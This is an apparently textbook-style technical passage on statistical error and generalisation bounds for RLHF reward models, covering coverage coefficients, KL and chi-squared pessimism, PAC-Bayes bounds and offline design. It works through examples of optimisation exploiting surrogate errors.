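Two steps turn this into a bound on rewards. The mean squared error in the predicted probability of winning is at most 2h². And if D is the largest difference in reward that the class allows, the slope of σ between −D and D is at least

γ = 1 / (2 + e^D + e^(−D)),

so an error in a reward difference is at most 1/γ times the error in the probability. Let MSE_diff be the mean squared error in the difference r(x, a) − r(x, b) when π₀ writes both answers. Then

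MSE_diff ≤ 2 ln(|R|/δ) / (γ² n).

With a million reward functions, 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, ln(|R|/δ)/n is 0.0017. If all the constants were one, the bound on the root-mean-square error would be about 0.04. For D = 1, the constant 2/γ² is about 52, which raises the bound to 0.29. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) contains a lemma of the same form for rewards between 0 and 1, with the constant 3e, or about 8, which gives 0.12. The examples below set the constants to one to keep the arithmetic simple, so the proven bounds are three to seven times as large as the errors shown.

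### Why the squared error falls as 1/n

The argument used for a list of forecasting rules would give a weaker result here. It would show that every function's average log-likelihood is within about √(ln|R|/n) of its expected value, so the expected log-likelihood of r̂ is within about the same order of the best possible. That gap is roughly a mean squared error, so the mean squared error would be of order √(ln|R|/n), or 0.04, and the root mean squared error would be 0.2.

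The sharper result is possible because functions close to the truth make almost the same predictions as the truth. Chance raises or lowers their likelihoods together, and most of it cancels when one compares them. Suppose s is at a root-mean-square distance t from r. Its expected disadvantage per record is about t², and the noise in the comparison is about t/√n. Among |R| functions the noise may reach t√(ln|R|/n), so s can overtake the truth only if

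t² ≤ t √(ln|R|/n), which means t² ≤ ln|R|/n.

### Where the exponential constant comes from

The factor 1/γ grows like e^D.

| Largest difference D | Better answer wins | 1/γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

An answer that is better by 10 loses about once in 22,000 comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, the company will probably never see it lose and so can't tell a difference of 10 from one of 15.

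One of the two factors of 1/γ in the bound can be removed. In m comparisons of the same two answers, the share of wins has variance p(1 − p)/m. To convert this into the variance of the estimated reward difference, we divide by the squared slope of the logistic function, p²(1 − p)², which gives 1/(m p(1 − p)). Accounting for the variance in the same way when converting Hellinger distance into reward error replaces 2/γ² with about 10/γ. At D = 5 this lowers the constant from 45,000 to 1,500, but the constant still grows exponentially in D.

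*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) concludes that raters should compare answers that are fairly close in reward, but Pukdee and colleagues find that a reward with large margins is easier to learn. These findings may be compatible, because when two answers are very unequal, it takes only a few comparisons to show which is better but a great many to show by how much.

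### From reward error to regret

The error bound describes pairs that π₀ wrote, and the company wants to use the reward model on a different policy. The transfer inequality for the coverage coefficient C(π) applies if one lets π write the first answer and π₀ the second. Let A(π) = J(π) − J(π₀) be the improvement over the reference policy, and Â(π) the improvement according to r̂. Then for every policy

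|Â(π) − A(π)| ≤ √( C(π) · MSE_diff ).

If π̂ has the highest surrogate reward in its class, its regret relative to π⋆ is at most the sum of this quantity for π⋆ and for π̂. With a million reward functions and constants set to one, the error bound for a single policy is as follows.

| Coverage coefficient | 10,000 comparisons | 1,000,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
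| 100 | 0.41 | 0.041 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.13 |

An error of 0.41 in the log-odds is the difference between winning 50% and 60% of the time. If π⋆ and π̂ both have a coverage coefficient of 100, the regret bound is 0.82, which is most of the range when D = 1. The number of reward functions matters much less, since increasing it from a million to a billion raises the error from 0.41 to 0.49.

### When a small error permits a large regret

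Suppose π₀ invents a refund policy with probability p, and such answers are worse by 1 than all others. A surrogate that rates them just above the others is wrong by 1 on pairs containing exactly one such answer, and right on all other pairs. Its mean squared error is therefore 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.0008 this is 0.0016, within the bound of 0.0017. A policy that maximises this surrogate invents a refund policy every time, and its regret is 1.

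More generally, a given MSE_diff permits a regret of g whenever some kind of answer is worse than the rest by g and has a reference probability p with

2p(1 − p) g² ≤ MSE_diff.

So no positive error on the training distribution is small enough to guarantee low regret for every reference policy. If every answer has at least a fixed probability p > 0 under π₀, then C(π) is at most 1/p for all policies, and enough comparisons make the regret arbitrarily small. But language models can write so many different answers that p is tiny.

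Such a mistake can easily happen. Among 10,000 comparisons, about 16 would include an answer with an invented refund policy. That answer should lose 73% of its comparisons, but in about 4% of datasets it wins at least half by chance. If there are a hundred independent, equally rare kinds of bad answer, we should expect about four to look at least as good as a normal answer.

A common safeguard is to maximise the surrogate minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of π from π₀. The policy that maximises this difference gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(a|x) · exp(r̂(x, a)/β). No answer becomes more than e^(D/β) times as likely as under π₀, so C(π̂) is at most e^(D/β). For D = 1 and β = 1, this limit is 2.7 and the error bound is 0.07. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the limit to 22,000, which makes the error bound useless.

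In the example, suppose answers that invent a refund policy have probability 0.0002, and their true reward is 1 lower than that of other answers, but the surrogate scores them 1 higher. The mean squared error is again 0.0016. The optimised policy gives such answers 0.05% of the time with β = 1 and 81% of the time with β = 0.1.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue that this penalty is too weak, and replace it by one based on the chi-squared divergence, which is equivalent to charging for C(π) itself. A short calculation shows why this helps. For any β > 0,

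√( C(π) · MSE_diff ) ≤ β C(π)/2 + MSE_diff/(2β).

Subtracting βC(π)/2 from the surrogate therefore gives a lower bound on the true improvement, apart from a term that is the same for all policies. By the general argument for pessimism, the policy that maximises this difference has a regret of at most

β C(π⋆) + MSE_diff/β,

whatever C(π̂) may be. The best choice of β makes this 2√(C(π⋆) · MSE_diff), or 0.12 if C(π⋆) is 2. A policy that always gives an answer with reference probability 0.0002 has a coverage coefficient of 5,000 but a Kullback-Leibler divergence of only ln 5,000, or 8.5. With the same β of 0.029, the first penalty is 72 and the second 0.25.

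The company doesn't know C(π⋆), so it can't compute the best β exactly, but the guarantee holds for any β. The practical algorithm of Huang, Zhan and colleagues combines the two penalties and needs no separate reward model.

### Linear rewards

A reward model with adjustable weights belongs to an infinite class, so the error bound needs a measure of class size other than |R|. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study rewards of the form r(x, a) = θ · φ(x, a), where φ(x, a) is a list of d known features of the question x and answer a. Training sets only the d weights θ. The features can come from a language model with its last layer removed.

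Only the difference z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b) affects a comparison. Let Σ be the average of the matrix zzᵀ over the records. Then (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ) is exactly the mean squared error in reward differences on the recorded pairs. Apart from a small correction for directions that the records do not cover, Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ it is at most a constant times

( d + ln(1/δ) ) / (γ² n).

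So d takes the place of ln|R|. The proof uses the gradient of the average log-likelihood at the true weights, which would be zero with unlimited data. With n comparisons, it is a random d-dimensional vector whose squared length, measured relative to Σ, is about d/n. The log-likelihood curves downwards at a rate of at least γ, so its peak cannot be further from the true weights than the gradient's length divided by γ. With 1,000 features and constants set to one, a root-mean-square error of 0.04 requires about 600,000 comparisons, compared with 10,000 for the list of a million functions.

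Zhu and colleagues show, using an example with four answers to one question, that a reward model can have a small error on the recorded pairs and still give its highest score to a poor answer.

| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The data contain n − 1 comparisons between answers 1 and 2, and one between answers 2 and 3. Answer 2 wins the comparison with answer 3 with probability 0.27. If it does, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight. Answers 1 and 2 then look better than 3 and 4, and choosing either of them loses at least 1. The other n − 1 comparisons can't correct the mistake because answers 1 and 2 both have the first feature. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

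Their pessimistic method considers all weights within the error bound and evaluates each policy by the least favourable of them. The penalty for a policy is the width of the error bound times

√( uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u ),

where u is the policy's average feature vector minus a fixed reference vector v. (If Σ has no inverse, a small multiple of the identity matrix is added to it.) Take v to be the features of answer 3, and n = 10,000. The factor is about 100 for answers 1 and 2, since only one record bears on the first feature. For answer 4 it is about 1. Answer 4 appears in no comparison at all, but it differs from answer 3 exactly as answer 1 differs from answer 2, and the records cover that difference thoroughly. The regret of the pessimistic choice falls in proportion to 1/√n.

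The penalty needs a reference vector v because comparisons determine only differences in reward. If two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them gives no information about the first weight, so without a reference vector the penalty could be arbitrarily large for both. Subtracting v = (1, 0) removes the first feature. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

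In general, the regret of the pessimistic choice is of order √(d/n) times the factor √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u), computed only for the comparison policy π⋆. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor on every problem where √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u) is at most a given limit. For reward functions that are not linear in their weights, the paper's bound contains an extra term that does not vanish as n grows.

Raters often rank several answers at once. The reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained on all the pairs from each ranking. Zhu and colleagues show that this works, but that maximising the likelihood of the whole ranking gives an estimate with smaller variance when there are many records.

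### Covering numbers and comparisons of whole episodes

For other infinite classes, a covering number can replace |R|. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) uses *brackets* instead. A bracket is a lower and an upper function that differ by at most ε in total over the two possible choices. The *bracketing number* 𝒩(ε) is the smallest number of brackets needed so that each reward function in the class has its choice probabilities inside one of them. For comparisons, the bracketing number is of the same order as the covering number.

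The union bound then runs over the upper functions. Each gives the recorded choices at least as high a likelihood as any reward function in its bracket, so if no upper function gives the data too high a likelihood, no reward function does either. An upper function's values for the two choices may sum to as much as 1 + ε instead of 1. Over n records, this inflates the likelihood by a factor of at most (1 + ε)ⁿ, which is below e when ε is 1/n. So ln 𝒩(1/n) replaces ln|R|, and only the constants change. For linear rewards with d features, ln 𝒩(1/n) is of order d ln n, slightly more than Zhu and colleagues need.

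Zhan and colleagues apply this to episodes of H steps, where a rater compares two whole episodes and never sees a reward for a single step. Their method first finds the maximum-likelihood reward function. It then keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a set distance of the maximum, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a reference distribution of episodes, usually one that produced part of the data. If the class contains the true reward and the transition probabilities are known, the regret relative to any target policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

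(C_r/γ) · √( ln(𝒩(1/n)/δ) / n ).

The coverage measure C_r is the largest ratio, over all functions in the class, of the error in the target policy's improvement to the root-mean-square error on the recorded pairs. It is at most the square root of the largest ratio of an episode's probability under the target policy to its probability in the data, and it can be much smaller for simple classes. It is zero when the target is the reference distribution, so the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference, with the same probability.

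Comparing whole episodes reintroduces the product of weights that planning with an estimated model avoided. Zhan and colleagues give examples in which the probability ratio is at most C at each step but C^H for whole episodes. They also prove that a limit on the ratio at each step is not enough. For any limit C > 1, there are problems where the regret is at least of order min(C − 1, 1) no matter how many comparisons there are, even when the reward is a sum over the steps.

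Finding the policy with the best worst case is computationally hard in general, so in practice the method needs an approximation. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies which comparisons to request. It makes the same assumption that the true reward lies in the class, and it also measures the size of the class by its bracketing number.

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) uses a different measure, the *alignment dimension*. Each reward function defines a rule that picks the better of two answers or leaves the comparison undecided, and the alignment dimension is the VC dimension of this class of rules. The paper shows that a finite alignment dimension is enough for learning and proves a matching necessity result.

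### Faster rates with a KL penalty

The regret bounds above contain the square root of the mean squared error, so halving them takes four times as many comparisons. Fewer are needed if one judges a policy by its reward minus the penalty β · KL. Let π_β be the policy that maximises this objective, and let π̂ maximise it with r̂ in place of r. The shortfall of π̂ is then exactly β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_β), which for small errors is about the variance of r̂ − r under the policy, divided by 2β. Near its maximum the objective changes only to second order, so the shortfall depends on the squared error, which falls as 1/n.

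*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* gives a guarantee of this kind for Bradley-Terry comparisons and rewards between 0 and 1, without any pessimism. To bring the shortfall below ε, it is enough to have

n ≥ (6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · ln(|R|/δ) / ε

comparisons, multiplied by a coverage term. For a million reward functions, ε = 0.01 and a coverage term of 1, this is about 200,000 comparisons at β = 1, 3 million at β = 0.5, and 10¹⁴ at β = 0.1. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) extends the approach to comparisons that the company collects while its policy is changing. There, the total shortfall over T rounds grows only with powers of ln T.

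How much of this dependence on β is unavoidable? *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) gives a partial answer for records that contain rewards instead of comparisons. In the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of

min( 1/(βε), 1/ε² ) · C · ln 𝒩(ε)

records, where C limits the coverage coefficient of the best regularised policy. The paper also gives a pessimistic method that achieves the 1/ε rate when the data cover only that policy. For ε = 0.01, the first factor is 100 at β = 1 and 10,000 at any β of 0.01 or less, so a very weak penalty brings no advantage. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, prove the first 1/ε rates for a penalty with the two distributions in the divergence exchanged. The slow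 rate returns there too when the penalty is weak.

These results bound how far π̂ is from the best regularised policy. That policy may still have a much lower true reward than an unpenalised policy could achieve, and a larger β improves the rates but also widens this gap in reward.

### When the true reward is outside the class

The proof for a finite class used the assumption that R contains r in only one step, to show that the fitted function has at least the likelihood of r. If R does not contain r, the fitted function still has at least the likelihood of the best function in R. The bound then gains a term for the distance between that best function and r, which more comparisons do not reduce. The coverage coefficient multiplies this term like the rest of the error. If this distance is a mean squared error of 0.001, it adds up to 0.32 to the error bound of a policy with coverage coefficient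 100.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of the assumption is unnecessary. The paper considers records with numerical scores for several answers to each question. It assumes that the true reward is the sum of a function in the class and an arbitrary function of the question alone, such as its difficulty. Fitting the scores directly leaves a term in the error bound for the part of this arbitrary function that the class can't represent. Fitting the differences between scores for the same question removes that term. In one example, fitting the scores directly fails, while fitting the differences gives a regret of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. For linear rewards neither method is always better, because taking differences can increase the variance. Bradley-Terry comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so they are also unaffected by the arbitrary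 function of the question.

Lee and colleagues also treat the number of questions separately from the number of answers. One term of the error falls only as the number of questions grows, so ten answers to each of 1,000 questions generally reduce the error less than one pair of answers to each of many more questions.

The problem is harder when no reward function can reproduce the raters' choices. Pukdee and colleagues prove that in this case, with unlimited data, the fit converges to the reward function whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in average Kullback-Leibler divergence. The average weights each pair of answers by how often it appears in the data, so the result can depend on which pairs the company asked about.

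Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted model gives all the answers the same reward. If the company rarely compares C with A, the model puts A first and C last, with a difference of nearly 1.4, although C usually beats A. If it rarely compares A with B, the model puts B first and A last.

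*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds a similar dependence on the choice of pairs when raters pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. Suppose a rater reads short answers properly but guesses on half of the comparisons between long ones. A long answer whose true reward is 2 higher than another's then wins 69% of the time instead of 88%, and the fitted difference is 0.8. More comparisons from the same raters make this estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to 2.

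## A neural network as the surrogate

Suppose the company's reward model is a neural network with 0.6 billion parameters of 16 bits each, trained on 300,000 comparisons. Its error rate is the share of comparisons in which it gives the losing answer the higher score. Only finitely many networks of this shape exist, so the formula for a finite list applies. The parameters take up 9.6 billion bits, which gives

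ln |R| = 9.6 billion × ln 2 ≈ 6.65 billion,

ε ≈ √( 6.65 billion / 600,000 ) ≈ 105.

With 95% probability, then, the error rate on the training comparisons is within 105 of the true error rate for every such network. This is correct but useless, because two error rates can't differ by more than 1. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous*. The sharper bound for maximum likelihood is also vacuous, because it guarantees only that the squared Hellinger distance, which never exceeds 1, is at most 22,000.

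A width of 0.05 would take 1.3 trillion comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, the company could use a class of at most about 2,160 bits at that width, or 135 parameters.

An empty bound is not evidence that the network generalises badly. The network might be wrong on 25% of the training comparisons and 26% of new ones, and the formula would still give 105, because it depends on the number of possible networks and not on which of them training tends to produce.

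### Networks that fit random labels

Counting the class more carefully would not be enough to solve this. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers once on the true labels and once on random labels. The images came from CIFAR10, which has ten categories, so guessing is right 10% of the time. The table gives the accuracies in per cent for training without explicit regularisation (added measures against overfitting).

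| Network | Parameters | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |

A bound that depends only on the class and the number of records is the same for the true labels as for the random ones. For the Inception network, it must be at least 0.90 to hold for the random labels, although the gap for the true labels is only 0.14.

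Random labels barely slowed training. On ImageNet, with about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network still fitted 95.2% of the random labels, and about 90% could be fitted even with regularisers switched on. Two regularisers, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, raised the small Inception network's test accuracy on true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of its accuracy did not depend on these regularisers. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the combination of a rich model class and good generalisation as a puzzle.

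### Norms and the limits of uniform bounds

One response is to restrict the class to networks that training on real data would reach. *Norm-based* bounds do this by depending on the size of the weights instead of their number. A typical bound takes the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, multiplies these factors together, and multiplies the product by a measure of how far training moved the weights. It then divides by √n and by the margin, the amount by which the correct category's score exceeds the others.

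Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, computed such bounds for five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits, one image at a time. As the number of training images, n, increased, the test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68 because the norms also increased. Using sixteen times as many images therefore reduced the test error by about 70% but made the bounds more than six times as large. The bounds behaved better with larger training batches.

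They then constructed an example in which no choice of class makes the uniform bound informative, even a class containing only the classifiers that the training algorithm produces. Each input has a label y, equal to 1 or −1, a few signal coordinates and m noise coordinates. The signal part is 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part z is normal with variance 32/m in each coordinate. One pass of gradient descent from zero produces a linear classifier with weights 2n·u on the signal and Σ yᵢzᵢ on the noise.

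The signal adds 2n·u · 2y·u = 4y to the score of any input. On a new input, the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/m). If m is 1,024n, the standard deviation is 1, and the classifier is wrong about three times in 100,000. On a training input, the noise adds about 32 in the direction of the correct label, because zᵢ is part of the weights.

Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set gives a dataset exactly as probable as the original. On the reversed inputs, the noise contributes about −32 to the correct side and the total is about −28, so the classifier trained on the original gets every input wrong. A uniform bound may fail on a fraction δ of datasets, but on the rest it must hold for every classifier in the class. If δ is at most 1/4, the bound must hold on both some original dataset and its reversed version. The classifier trained on that original has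 almost no true error but an error rate of 1 on the reversed version, so the bound's width must be nearly 1.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network with 100,000 hidden units. The task was to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. The test error was small and fell as the training set grew. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points.

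The theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit errors in both directions. In the example, the reversed dataset makes a good classifier look bad. Optimisation carries the opposite risk, that a bad choice looks good, and the theorem would not apply to a bound on that error alone. However, Nagarajan and Kolter note that existing techniques give two-sided bounds and that making them one-sided is hard. They also leave open whether uniform bounds work for training with explicit regularisation.

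*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) replies that a uniform bound can still be part of the explanation. It compares the trained classifier with a stand-in from a class with a small uniform error. In the linear example, removing the noise weights gives a stand-in that is always right. The original classifier disagrees with it on about three new inputs in 100,000, so the original's true error can't be larger than that. This argument needs a bound on the disagreement, which here comes from knowing the distribution of the noise.

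The result is also consistent with the classical theory. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning a class under every possible distribution and still fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

### Shorter descriptions and PAC-Bayes

The union bound for a list gives each of the |R| functions an equal share δ/|R| of the permitted failure probability. The shares need not be equal. Suppose the company assigns each function s a weight P(s) before it sees the comparisons, with weights that sum to at most 1. It can then allow s to fail with probability δ·P(s). Let L(s) be the true error rate of s and L̂(s) its error rate on the n training comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every s at once,

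L(s) ≤ L̂(s) + √( ( ln(1/P(s)) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2n) ).

Functions with a large weight get a narrow bound. A natural choice is to give more weight to functions with short descriptions. If a fixed code describes s in c bits, one can choose P so that ln(1/P(s)) is at most c ln 2 + 2 ln c, where the second term accounts for stating the length of the description. The parameter count then affects the bound only through how far the network can be compressed.

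A reward model usually starts from an existing language model. If the comparisons played no part in making that model, the company has to describe only the changes it makes to the parameters, not the original parameters. With 300,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, changes that fit into 1,000 bits give a width of 0.034, 10,000 bits give 0.11, and 100,000 bits give 0.34.

A *PAC-Bayes* bound extends this to random choices of network. The name combines "probably approximately correct", a term for guarantees of this kind, with the Bayesian idea of a prior. *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning* (2025) states the theorem for reward models. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q over reward functions satisfies

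E_Q[L(s)] ≤ E_Q[L̂(s)] + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) ) / (2(n − 1)) ).

P is the *prior*, a distribution that the company fixes before it sees the comparisons. It need not describe anyone's beliefs, and a poor choice only makes the bound wider. Q is the *posterior*, which may depend on the comparisons in any way. The left-hand side is the average true error rate of a function drawn from Q, and the first term on the right is the corresponding error rate on the training data. KL(Q‖P) is the average under Q of ln(Q(s)/P(s)) and measures how far training has moved the distribution from P. The term ln(n/δ) widens the bound so that it holds for every Q at once with the chosen confidence.

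The proof rests on an inequality that holds for any function g:

E_Q[g] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(g)].

Let Δ(s) be L(s) − L̂(s) where this is positive, and zero elsewhere, and let g = 2(n − 1)Δ². For a fixed s, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the average of exp(g) over all the datasets the company could have had is at most n. The same is true of E_P[exp(g)], because P does not depend on the data. By Markov's inequality, E_P[exp(g)] is at most n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, 2(n − 1)·E_Q[Δ²] is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) for every Q. The theorem follows because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares.

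If Q always picks the same function s, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(s)), as in the compression bound. It can be much smaller if Q is spread out. Suppose P adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each starting weight, and Q adds the same noise to each trained weight. KL(Q‖P) is then the squared distance between the starting and trained weights, divided by 2σ². If training moved the weights a distance of 30σ, KL(Q‖P) is 450 and the width is 0.028. Neither value depends directly on the number of parameters.

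But the noisy network must still predict well. Noise of size σ in each of 0.6 billion parameters moves the weights by about 24,500σ, some 800 times as far as training did. If that much noise makes the network's predictions poor, E_Q[L̂(s)] is large and the bound is again useless. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in their examples too.

### Bounds for language models and reward models

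Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models by compressing the model heavily. They trained GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, by adjusting a much shorter list of numbers that determined all the changes to its random starting weights. The loss, which is the average number of bits needed to encode each token (a word or part of a word), has no upper limit, so they capped it by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing.

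| Model | Bound on the loss | Measured loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed GPT-2 | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | – | 15.62 |

The ordinary model is far better than the compressed one, which often writes ungrammatical text, but only the compressed model has a non-vacuous bound. With the same method, models with 354 to 849 million parameters had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10, slightly better than the smallest model's.

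These bounds treat each document as one record. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) instead count tokens, which are far more numerous. Tokens in a document are not independent, but each token's loss minus its expected value given the preceding text averages out much as independent errors do. With 1.2 trillion tokens, this gives non-vacuous bounds for LLaMA2-70B (70 billion parameters) after ordinary compression to between two and four bits per parameter. At two bits, the square-root term in the bound is about 0.20 before it is multiplied by the range of the loss. The guarantee covers new next tokens after texts that appeared in the training data, but not new texts.

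Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, explain why such bounds need not get worse as models grow. For a given amount of computation, the best results come from training on about 20 tokens per parameter, whatever the size of the model, so the description length per token stays roughly constant. In their worked example, with three bits per parameter, the bound exceeds the training loss by about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats per token, and uniform guessing gives a loss of about 11.

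The company's reward model has 2,000 parameters per comparison, while these language models have one twentieth of a parameter per token. The first ratio is 40,000 times the second, so compression that is good enough for a language model's training text does not help here.

A recent alternative counts active *features* (patterns in a model's internal activity) instead of parameters. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, compared with 17.97 for guessing. For GPT-2 Small, the bound was 14.84 bits with a calibration set of 200,000, but with a set of 32,000 it rose to 20.11, which is too high to be informative.

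Fine-tuning is a more favourable case because only the changes to the original model count towards the size of the class. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on tasks such as mathematics and programming, using rewards from automatic checks such as running a program on test cases. They first trained a large set of adjustable weights. They then trained a copy of the original model to imitate the fine-tuned one using very few adjustable numbers, and rounded these to five levels. The compressed model kept 84–97% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Its guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the original model's accuracy and within 6–11% of its own measured accuracy.

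The bound's complexity penalty depends only on the length of the final model's description, so the search for that model could use any number of parameters. Training the 4-billion-parameter model directly with LoRA, a common method for fine-tuning with fewer adjustable weights, gave a bound too loose to guarantee anything, even at LoRA's smallest setting. The training sets had between 439,000 and 2.5 million tasks, and few collections of human comparisons are that large. The reward also came from a check rather than a learned reward model, so the bound only had to cover generalisation from training tasks to new tasks of the same kind.

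*VRM* (2026) derives a PAC-Bayes bound on the share of preferences that a learned reward model gets wrong. *VeriBound* (2026) does the same for models that score individual reasoning steps, and reports that its bounds are tight within a constant factor, though such a factor can still be large enough to make a bound uninformative.

A small preference error is also not enough to make the surrogate trustworthy once a policy has been optimised against it. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), the PAC-Bayes term for the choice of policy shrinks as the number of prompts grows. A separate term combines reward error and coverage, as in the transfer inequality, and more prompts don't reduce it.

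One could also skip training, ask an existing language model to judge the answers, and choose only the wording of the instruction. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the logarithm of the number of 20-token instructions is 216. The width is 0.019 for 300,000 comparisons but 1.05 for 100. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) addresses this small-data case with priors that favour some prompts over others.

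### A test on fresh comparisons

The company can learn the error rate of its finished reward model far more cheaply. If it collects 5,000 fresh comparisons and uses them only for testing, Hoeffding's inequality for a single function gives

√( ln(40) / 10,000 ) ≈ 0.019,

whether the network has 135 parameters or 0.6 billion. Zhu, Alur and Kang make the same observation about their own bounds: on data that played no part in choosing the model, the penalty for its description length disappears.

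But the test measures average error on comparisons like those it contains, so it can easily miss a rare kind of bad answer that an optimiser would then favour, like the invented refund policies. The training bounds have the same limitation, since they also concern average error on data like the training data. Even with a perfect compression method, the company therefore could not tell what happens after optimisation.

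### Designing molecules and materials

In offline design, a laboratory measures many molecules or materials, fits a network that predicts the measured property from the design, and then searches over the network's inputs for the design with the highest prediction. In the notation used so far, the design is the action and the distribution of past designs is the reference policy. A policy that always proposes one new design has a very large coverage coefficient, or an infinite one if that design has zero probability under the reference policy.

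Suppose the true quality of an alloy is 4x(1 − x), where x is the share of one metal. A laboratory that doesn't know this formula has only samples with x between 0 and 0.2. The best straight line through them is 0.027 + 3.2x. Its root-mean-square error is 0.012, and it would have about the same error on fresh samples from that range. The line is highest at x = 1, where it predicts a quality of 3.2 but the true quality is 0.

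Networks made of ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, behave similarly, because their predictions also continue in straight lines far enough from the data. They can also err in many more directions. For example, there are about 10^30 possible DNA sequences of 50 letters, and any set of measurements covers only a tiny fraction of them.

*Conservative objective models*, which Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, lower the predictions where the search is likely to go. For each past design x with measured value y, the method takes some steps of gradient ascent on the network f, which change the design so as to raise its prediction, and calls the result x′. It then trains f to minimise

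½ E[(f(x) − y)²] + α ( E[f(x′)] − E[f(x)] ).

The first part of the training objective fits the network to the measurements. The second penalises it for predicting higher values at the designs the search reaches than at the recorded ones. This penalty is a form of pessimism, but it does not come from a confidence bound, and someone has to choose α.

In the alloy example, let x′ be x + 0.1. The penalty then lowers the slope of the line from 3.2 to 3.2 − 30α, so the slope is 1.7 for α = 0.05 and zero for α of about 0.107. As long as the slope is positive, the line is still highest at x = 1. The penalty can produce a peak near the data only if the model is flexible enough to bend. Keeping the search short also helps. If the laboratory starts from its best sample, at x = 0.2, and stops at 0.3, the true quality rises from 0.64 to 0.84. Testing more samples between 0 and 0.2 would not show how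 far the search can safely go, because that requires measurements outside that range.

Design-Bench, by Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, compares methods for this problem on tasks that include designing DNA sequences, superconducting materials and robot bodies. One task uses eight-letter DNA sequences. There are only 65,536 of these, so the benchmark can look up the measured value of any proposal. Nobody has made most of the superconductors that a method might propose, so the benchmark scores proposals for that task with another model, fitted to a larger set of measurements. That model may also be wrong about unfamiliar materials. Plain gradient ascent does well on some tasks and badly on others.

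### Large value models and large policy models

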